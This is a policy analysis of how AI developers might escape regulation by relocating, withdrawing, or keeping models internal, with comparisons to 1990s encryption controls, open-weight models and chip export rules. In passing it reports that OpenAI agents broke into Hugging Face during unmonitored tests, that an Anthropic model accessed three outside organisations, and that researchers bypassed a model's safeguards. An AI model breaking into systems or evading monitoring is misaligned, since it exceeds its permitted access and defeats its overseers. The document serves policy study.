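The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever that company is based. A company outside the EU must normally appoint a representative in the EU before doing so, which gives the authorities a contact. General-purpose models can perform many different tasks, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains, and the most advanced ones carry extra duties because they may cause large-scale harm. The act presumes this "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing systemic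 risk.

California's SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it doesn't mention where the developer is headquartered. California's courts still need some connection between the developer and the state, which sales to Californians would normally provide. In 2023 the US Supreme Court took a generous view of state laws that affect businesses elsewhere. It let California keep its ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all of those pigs. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, covers models above the same threshold that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

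| | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Placing a model on the EU market | Training a model; some duties start at release | Developing, deploying or operating a model at least partly in New York |
| Threshold for the main safety duties | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue |
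| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026 | Due in January 2027 |

A developer can escape a threshold counted in operations without moving. If it learns to train an equally capable model with fewer operations, that model may fall below the threshold, and the two American laws would then no longer cover it.

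The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents, test models, require developers to reduce risks and, in serious cases, ask them to withdraw a model from the market. Models that were on sale before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The EU has postponed the act's rules on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

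The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that more than 30 developers received them.

American developers may not need to leave a state to escape its rules, because the federal government could override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but his order can't override a state law without Congress or a court. California's SB 53 was still in force in mid-September 2026, when OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it complied. Forlini (2026) also reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s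 AI safety law with latest model releases* that Sam Altman was calling for federal regulation. He could prefer a single set of rules without wanting weaker ones, but a federal law that displaced SB 53 would release every developer from it.

### Threats to leave and what followed

In May 2023 Altman said in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act, then still a draft, but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI has stayed in the EU and has since opened an office in Dublin. It has also signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the act (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Legislators changed the draft considerably before they adopted it in 2024, and OpenAI was one of many companies lobbying them, so Altman's remark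 may have had some influence.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned about four weeks later with fuller privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

Meta has carried out a threat to withhold AI models from the EU, but it lost hardly any direct revenue because it gave its Llama models away free. In July 2024 it said it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, because European regulation was unpredictable. The licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 then barred people and companies based in the EU from using those models. The dispute was mainly about data protection law and the use of Europeans' posts for training, since the AI Act's duties for such models did not start until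 August 2025.

Meta did, however, keep Facebook and Instagram in Europe. It had warned investors in early 2022 that it would probably be unable to offer them there if it could not send users' data to the United States. In May 2023 Ireland's regulator fined it €1.2 billion and ordered it to stop sending the data. Meta appealed, and two months later a new agreement between the EU and the United States gave it a legal basis for the transfers. Meta has refused to sign the AI code of practice, but the AI Act still applies to the company.

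Developers have been more willing to delay products in Europe than to leave. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the US in December 2024 and in the EU at the end of February 2025. A delay of a few months does a developer little harm and gives it time to see how strict the regulator is.

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take safety precautions, including having a way to shut the models down. OpenAI wrote that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, replied that it applied to any developer doing business in California, so a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters.

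Wiener was right about the law, but OpenAI's warning was partly about how people would react to it. A founder who dislikes California's attitude to AI may start a company in Texas even if the same rule applies there. The warning was never tested, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He signed SB 53 a year later, and within weeks OpenAI promised to stay in California and expand. That is weak evidence against the warning, because SB 53 demands much less than SB 1047 would have, and OpenAI needed the state's consent to its restructuring at the time.

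### What it would cost to leave Europe

A rough calculation with invented figures suggests why developers keep their main products in Europe. Suppose a developer has worldwide revenue of €10 billion a year, keeps half of its EU revenue after the cost of serving customers there, and spends €50 million a year complying with the AI Act. The act's maximum fine, 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, would be €300 million. Withdrawing would cost the developer half of its EU revenue, so the loss depends on how much of the €10 billion comes from the EU.

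| Cost in € million | EU share of revenue: 20% | EU share of revenue: 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Complying for a year | 50 | 50 |
| Maximum fine | 300 | 300 |
| Profit lost in a year by withdrawing | 1,000 | 100 |

The developer with a 20 per cent share would rather pay the maximum fine every year than leave. The one with a 2 per cent share would also comply, since complying costs it 50 and leaving costs it 100, but it would leave if it expected a full fine each year. With these margins, the maximum fine exceeds the yearly cost of leaving for any developer that earns less than 6 per cent of its revenue in the EU. The EU therefore has the least leverage over companies with little European business, including those that give their models away.

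In the opening section's formula, L is €1 billion a year for the first developer. If no other country has the same rule, r is zero, and the developer would rather withdraw than comply with an order costing more than €1 billion a year. An order to rebuild its main model at a cost of €1.5 billion a year would exceed that limit. The AI Office's harshest measure, taking a model off the EU market, would cost the developer about as much as withdrawing it voluntarily, so it wouldn't deter a developer that is ready to withdraw.

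Staying and ignoring the rules might be cheaper than either. If compliance costs €50 million and the fine is €300 million, a developer that cared only about money would comply only if the chance of a full fine each year were above one in six. That chance depends on the AI Office, which told Soares in July that it had 145 staff, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, wanted the office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models.

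Developers can also hope for help from their own government. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay a very big price. If such threats make the Commission hesitate, even developers that have neither moved nor withdrawn anything are less likely to be fined.

### Manus and the reach of Beijing

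Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. Its founders started the business in Wuhan and Beijing and introduced the agent in March 2025. Chinese state media celebrated it as the country's next DeepSeek. That summer the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026).

The founders had reasons to get away from both governments. American rules largely bar investment in Chinese AI, and the US Treasury was reportedly looking into money that Manus had taken from the Californian investor Benchmark. Gordon (2026) points out in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* that a company in Singapore might also find it easier to buy advanced American chips. In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion. It promised that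 no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would end its operations in China. According to Fortune (2025), this would help Meta avoid trouble with American politicians.

China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 that it would examine Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) relays a Financial Times report, based on three unnamed people, that the authorities summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to a meeting in Beijing in March, questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave the country. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, prohibited the purchase in a single sentence and told the parties to withdraw. It gave no reasons and did not name Meta, according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta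 from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

The deal had closed four months earlier, and Manus's employees had already joined Meta's AI team. Meta said the purchase had complied fully with the law, but it still gave in. By August, a group of Manus's former investors had bought the company back for $2 billion, as Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) reports. A person close to Manus told Caixin that the Chinese technology group Tencent had taken over Benchmark's old stake and was now the largest shareholder. Caixin's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After Meta Deal Collapses* (2026) reported that the founders were running an independent company again at the start of September. In October, Yu's *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (2026) described Manus as competing in China again.

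Beijing acted under 2021 rules that let it review foreign investments for their effect on national security, and this was the first time it had used them to unwind a completed deal. According to O'Melveny, a law firm that advises on such deals, the other possible tools were less useful because export and data rules could not undo a change of ownership, and a competition case would have needed evidence and published reasons. The order referred to the Manus "project" rather than to any company, which suited a case where the legal owner was in Singapore but the founders and much of the technology came from China.

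The legal wording probably mattered less than Beijing's leverage over the people and companies involved. If the reports of the travel ban are right, Beijing could keep the founders in China. Tencent and other early backers do most of their business there, and Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. A start-up whose founders stayed in Singapore and whose backers had nothing in China would have been harder to bring back.

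For Manus, L was small and r turned out to be close to 1, although its founders had presumably thought r was much lower. Like the firm in the opening section that misjudges an overseer's reach, they paid for the move and then had to obey anyway. Later founders will not make that mistake, and Gordon expects some of them to set up abroad from the beginning. By keeping Manus, Beijing may have lost other companies that it will never be able to summon.

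The order also dealt only with ownership. Beijing wanted to keep a valuable technology under Chinese control, and there is no public evidence that it was worried about the agent's safety. Returning the shares could not undo what Meta's engineers had learned from Manus's staff in the meantime.

### Models used only inside the developer

All the ways out described so far have some cost, even if it is only a few months' sales. If a rule applies only when a model is sold, a developer can avoid it more cheaply by keeping the model for its own use. The developer loses the revenue from selling that model, but the model can still write software, run experiments and help train the next one.

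The July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face made it a practical question whether AI rules cover models before release, because it resulted from OpenAI's internal testing of models, including an unreleased one. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) sets out the difficulty under the EU's AI Act. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A "provider" is somebody who places a model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time. Together, these definitions suggest that the duties to test a model, secure it and report incidents don't apply until the developer releases it.

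The rules may still reach some models before release. The code of practice commits its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to managing systemic risks during development as well as after release, so if a developer later sells a model, the AI Office can ask what happened during training. The act's preamble also exempts purely internal use only if it is not essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A model that writes the code for a company's products might fail the first condition, and one that breaks into somebody else's computers might fail the second. But a preamble only guides interpretation, and a model that never leaves the laboratory and harms nobody outside it seems clearly exempt, however dangerous it might be.

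The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that the requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and a case in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, lawyers dispute whether the act covers these incidents, but the office did not wait for them to settle the question. Both companies sell other models in the EU and want to keep doing so, which gives them a reason to answer even if the act turns out not to cover the incidents.

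California deals with internal use more directly. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the internal risks, normally every three months. The public doesn't see these summaries, and the developer doesn't have to publish a report on a particular model until it releases that model. So California learns more than the EU about unreleased models, but SB 53 gives it no power to approve or stop their use.

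SB 53 also leaves the content of the framework largely to the developer. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, told Fortune that it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A developer must keep its promises or risk a fine, so it has a reason to promise less.

Critics think OpenAI has done this, because its binding Frontier Governance Framework commits it to less than its voluntary Preparedness Framework and largely leaves out internal use. Not For Private Gain also points out that the binding framework doesn't make OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding when a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI answers that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and that the newer document shows how its practices meet particular legal requirements.

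The binding framework is broader than the Preparedness Framework in one respect, because it has a category for loss of control, meaning that an AI system slips out of human direction. OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for this and three other dangers. Forlini reports that OpenAI published no tiers for GPT-5.6, released in July, or for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations of SB 53 this year. Three fines of up to $1 million each would cost OpenAI at most $3 million, while the invented developer above could owe the EU €300 million. Bad publicity may worry OpenAI more than the fines. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in may require a judge to consider how carefully a company must supervise its internal tests.

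Legislators could close the gap by making every duty start when a model is developed. Huxiu reports that an Illinois AI safety measure already names development as a trigger, though the main disclosure duties in American state laws still start at release. A rule triggered by development would cover models that nobody sells, but it would depend more on where the work happens, because a state has a weaker claim over a laboratory abroad that sells nothing to its residents. A developer could then escape the rule by moving its researchers and computers, which would not work under a rule tied to sale.

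### Britain's proposal for common principles

If most countries had the same rules, a developer would gain little by moving its headquarters or its laboratories. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a step in that direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four principles for international agreement:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
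2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" based on these principles. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, is to publish details of possible international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

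None of the four principles depends on a sale. Burnham's main worry was AI that improves itself with little human involvement, which would happen inside a laboratory, possibly long before any release. An agreement based on these principles could therefore cover the internal use that the EU's rules largely miss. The G20 also includes the United States, China and the EU, which are home to nearly all the leading developers, though Singapore is not a member.

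So far the proposal has no inspectors with a right of entry and no penalties, and Burnham has only asked companies to be open and offered to evaluate their models. International banking rules also began as recommendations, and countries agreed on a rule for shutting out badly supervised banks only after BCCI collapsed. A compact with such a rule would raise r for any developer that wants to sell in the G20, including one based in Singapore, but would do less about a laboratory outside the G20 that sells nothing.

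The US government may be the harder obstacle. In the spring of 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. He was objecting to a discussion with Chinese experts, not to the British plan, but a compact that binds American developers would need his government's agreement.

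## Technology that others can rebuild: encryption in the 1990s and open AI models

The AI laws of the European Union and California bind developers that want customers there, but they can't stop someone else from building what a developer agrees not to build. The United States ran into this problem in the 1990s, when it tried to keep foreigners from getting strong encryption by restricting American exporters. The penalties were severe and most companies obeyed, yet by 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions. AI models are now spreading much as encryption did. The main difference is that training a leading model takes thousands of scarce chips, whereas a programmer could write an encryption program on a home computer.

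### The key-length limits

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. If the method is sound, an eavesdropper can do little better than try every possible key, so the protection depends on the key's length in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about a trillion 40-bit keys and 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys. No existing computer could try more than a tiny fraction of all 128-bit keys.

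Until the end of 1996, American law classed most encryption products as munitions, along with tanks and missiles. Exporters needed a licence from the State Department, which consulted the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency that intercepts foreign communications. Anyone who exported without one risked ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. From 1992, software companies could get quick approval for products with 40-bit keys. Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the weaker version in eight days, mostly on ordinary workstations.

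The government then moved control of commercial encryption to the Commerce Department and allowed 56-bit keys for companies that promised to add a way for the authorities to recover a user's key. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, showed that 56-bit keys were also weak by finding one in under three days with a machine that had cost less than $250,000.

### PGP and the Bernstein case

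In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, gave away an email encryption program called PGP (Pretty Good Privacy). Copies soon reached the internet and other countries. Programmers in the Netherlands and New Zealand helped write the second version, released in 1992, which used a 128-bit cipher designed in Switzerland. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. A conviction could not have recalled the copies already distributed, though it might have frightened other programmers.

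The export rules covered software on a disk but not printed books. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and rebuilt the program from it.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, but the State Department told him he needed an arms exporter's licence. He sued in 1995 to challenge the rules. The trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, held that source code is speech, so the government could not require a licence before he published it. An appeal court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, but it withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the rules changed before the rehearing, so Bernstein's victory never became a binding precedent on appeal. In April 2000, a different appeal court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First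 Amendment protects source code, though it left the government some room to regulate.

### The count of foreign products and the rules of 2000

By then, foreign buyers had plenty of suppliers outside the United States. In June 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University published a survey, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*. They counted 805 hardware and software encryption products from 35 foreign countries, an increase of 149 in 18 months. Britain made the most, followed by Germany, Canada, Australia and Switzerland. At least 167 used strong ciphers that American companies could not freely export.

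The controls bound American companies that stayed in the business almost completely, but they didn't apply to competitors in Munich or Zurich. Harsher penalties would have made American companies obey more carefully, but German customers could still have bought the same German products. Some of the work also moved abroad. The American company RSA Data Security opened an Australian subsidiary in January 1999 and hired two local programmers, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, who had already written a free version of the encryption used on the web. Their code became the basis of OpenSSL, which much of the internet still uses.

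In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export mass-market products with keys of any length after a single technical review, except to seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. Programmers could post publicly available source code if they notified the government. Foreign competition was one cause of the change. The software industry was also lobbying hard, many members of Congress backed a bill to remove the controls, and the government might have lost Bernstein's lawsuit.

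### What the delay was worth

Intelligence officials wanted to slow the spread of strong encryption and never expected to keep it from everyone. A count of encryption products understates their success, because a listed product may have few users. Most people use whatever comes with their computer, and American companies supplied most of the world's browsers and operating systems. As long as these came with 40-bit keys, the NSA could presumably read a good deal of foreign traffic that it otherwise could not have read.

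A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, took this argument seriously in 1996. Most of its members received secret briefings. The committee accepted that export controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption abroad and recommended loosening rather than abolishing them.

Nobody outside the agencies can apply the opening section's delay test to these controls, because the value of the intelligence gained is secret. The controls led to lost sales and years of weak protection for ordinary users abroad. Their effects on security lasted until at least 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could force up-to-date browsers to fall back on the old export-grade keys, because many websites still accepted them. The controls probably worked best against people who were careless about security, since a careful spy or criminal could install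 PGP.

### How far open models trail the best closed ones

The nearest equivalent of PGP today is the open-weight model, an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its developer can't recall it after release, and users can strip out its safeguards. If an overseer orders one laboratory to withhold a dangerous ability, the delay lasts at most until an open model has the same ability, so the lag of open models behind closed ones limits how long such an order can work.

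*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days before an open model's release a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index of benchmark tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 4 November 2026 with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December nobody had released a better open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag shrinks when someone releases a strong open model and then grows by a day each day until the next one, so measuring it only on release dates understates how far behind open models usually are.

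Epoch AI, a research organisation, dealt with this by averaging over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Since the scores are estimates, it recalculated them many times from resampled test results, and counted the open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. This test is lenient, and requiring the open model's score to be strictly higher would raise the average lag from four months to six.

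The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged much further behind on the eight private ones, whose questions developers can't practise on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead measured the lag by the length of task that models can handle. Mozilla promotes open software, but its result is close to Epoch's.

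Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of AI models' hacking ability in the summer of 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely hindered the tests. One open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, and the testers asked again. Open models had trailed the frontier by six to ten months for most of 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch's separate index of hacking ability and got a figure at the upper end of AISI's range.

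| Estimate | Basis | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | One benchmark index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days; 177 for the best American one |
| Epoch AI | Average over January–May 2026 | 4 months; 6 on the stricter test |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking tests | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Index of hacking ability | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public and private benchmarks | 4–6 months (public); 8–10 (private) |

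These estimates all exclude models that the closed laboratories have not released, so the real lag is probably longer. It is still short compared with the time a legislature needs to pass a law. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards.

### What a laboratory loses by halting alone

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. If one laboratory halts for six months and a rival carries on at that pace, the rival ends up ahead by a factor of

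2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2.

If both laboratories began with models that could complete 20-hour tasks, the rival's model could now complete tasks of about 63 hours. When the first laboratory resumes at its old pace, it stays six months behind, and the rival's models can still complete tasks 3.2 times as long.

Open models would also overtake the halted laboratory. If they are three months behind when a six-month halt begins and keep improving, they would reach the laboratory's level about halfway through. For the remaining three months, anyone could download a model better than the laboratory's best.

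The factor depends heavily on the doubling time. Mozilla, fitting earlier METR data, estimated a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, which would reduce the factor to 2.1. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take over the same tasks, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, which keeps the factor between about 2.9 and 3.6. The task lengths are much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Such an error would mostly cancel out in a comparison of two laboratories, since it affects both.

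A model that can complete tasks 3.2 times as long isn't 3.2 times as useful or as dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks with answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a report that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

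Results at work may lag further behind. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths projected from benchmarks with the companies' own internal data. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the projections were 33 times too long at OpenAI and 41 times too long at Google. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than projected. A laboratory that halted might therefore lose less in practical work than section 3.2 suggests.

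The calculation also assumes that rivals would advance just as fast if the leading laboratory halted. Some rivals learn from the leader's published methods, and others train their models on a leading model's answers, as OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing in January 2025. If the leader stopped, those rivals would have less to copy and might slow down. Nobody has measured how much they would slow, and the effect would be small if another leading laboratory carried on.

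### Staff who leave and found a rival

A technology can be replicated more quickly when the people who built it leave and build it again. Anthropic's seven co-founders had all worked at OpenAI before starting the company in 2021. Two leading figures in OpenAI's 2023 board crisis also left and started companies. Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, and Mira Murati launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Mistral, a French company founded in 2023 by people from Google DeepMind and Meta, published the weights of its first models.

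These founders took their knowledge with them, as California law largely allows, but left the models and computers behind. A small team can rebuild a method from memory in weeks. To train a leading model with it, the team needs investors with billions of dollars and a supplier with spare chips, and these founders were famous enough to find both.

Leaving an organization to be more careful elsewhere has mixed results. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with its approach to safety. Had they stayed, they might have won some arguments, or been ignored as the Superalignment team later was. The company they founded has a trust to oversee it, but it also competes with OpenAI, which gave OpenAI another reason to hurry. If the new company held back, others could take the opportunities it passed up, as Fried and Reiter warned about companies with mission guardians.

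### Plutonium and chips

Knowledge of how to build a nuclear weapon spread long ago. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no experience of bombs to design one from public sources, and within three years they had a credible design. Very few states have built one since, partly because the material is hard to make. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a bomb. Producing either takes large plants that inspectors can visit and that are often visible in satellite images.

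The controls have not always worked. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Even so, nine states have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 there might be within about a decade. Alliances and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty are part of the reason.

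Advanced chips are the closest thing in AI to plutonium. Nvidia designs most of them, Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best chips to China. But chips are also ordinary merchandise, sold by the million, and companies want to sell more of them. American policy has also changed with politics. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip previously barred from China, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

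The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Chip controls can work despite more smuggling than plutonium controls can, because a few kilograms of plutonium may be enough for a bomb, while training a leading model takes many thousands of chips running together. But a country has to make or smuggle new material for every bomb, whereas anyone can copy an open-weight model for almost nothing once it has been trained, whether or not the chips were smuggled.

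The number of chips needed for a given level of ability also falls quickly, while the physics of plutonium doesn't change. On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150, a difference within the margin of error. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took less than a tenth as many operations as training GPT-5, though it labels its GPT-5 figure speculative.

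A company that can't buy chips can rent them abroad. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives so their company could train a model on rented Nvidia chips there. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the American export office advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, which would let the office regulate remote access, was still before Congress at the end of June 2026.

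Another bill, the Chip Security Act of May 2025, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. One method is to time a chip's replies to a trusted server. For example, a server in Singapore could send a challenge that only that chip can answer, using a secret key built into it. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer returns within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. It can't be in Shanghai, from which the round trip would take at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler could make the chip seem farther from the server by delaying its reply, but not closer. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built location software for customers who want it, but it opposes building remote "kill switches" into its chips. Checking location would help against smuggling but not against rental, because a chip in Malaysia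 can be rented out without leaving its declared location.

### The 2026 export controls on two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the American government applied export controls to AI models themselves. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of such powers against a particular frontier model. The two models shared an underlying system. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small group working on cyber defence.

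The Commerce Department's letter, which arrived on 12 June, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Other Anthropic models were exempt. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. DW reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in a letter seen by Reuters, listed commitments Anthropic had made in return, including one to detect and address security risks proactively.

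The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs, as Lawfare explains. It had sent Nvidia such letters in 2025 about chips bound for China, according to HSF Kramer. Applying such a letter to a model was legally doubtful. The department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but its order covered foreigners of every nationality. The department also treated use of a model over the internet as an export, contrary to its earlier advice. Mayer Brown warns that this reasoning could extend to many other cloud services, and it would presumably also cover rented chips. One of Anthropic's customers sued, but the department lifted the order within three weeks.

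The government acted after learning that Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order kept foreigners from getting help they could already get from a Chinese company. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that a consistent policy would have restricted other laboratories' models too. The order would have been easier to defend if the technique had unlocked Mythos 5's much stronger hacking abilities, but Anthropic says it did not.

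The R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, argued that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. That seems too strong, because a closed model running on its developer's or a cloud company's computers also has a chokepoint. Anthropic shut off access worldwide within hours, which nobody could have done with PGP in 1991. The order also had some effect on safety, because during the 18 days of controls Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also refuses harmless requests more often.

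The same order would have been useless against a model whose weights were already public. Raschka's figures show how soon open-weight models reached Fable 5's general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, scored higher than Fable 5 on the benchmark index, and on 1 December Amazon published an open-weight model, Ergo, that matched it. The index doesn't specifically measure hacking ability, so either model may be worse than Fable 5 at finding vulnerabilities. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Such a ban could have stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, but not Moonshot from publishing Kimi.

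## Automated monitors of AI agents

AI developers also have to oversee agents on their own computers, but these agents work too fast and in too many copies for people to follow. Developers partly use automated monitors, which are programs that watch what an agent does or writes and flag or stop some of it. A monitor covers only the systems it runs on. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during tests that OpenAI had left outside its main monitoring.

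### What a monitor reads and who can switch it off

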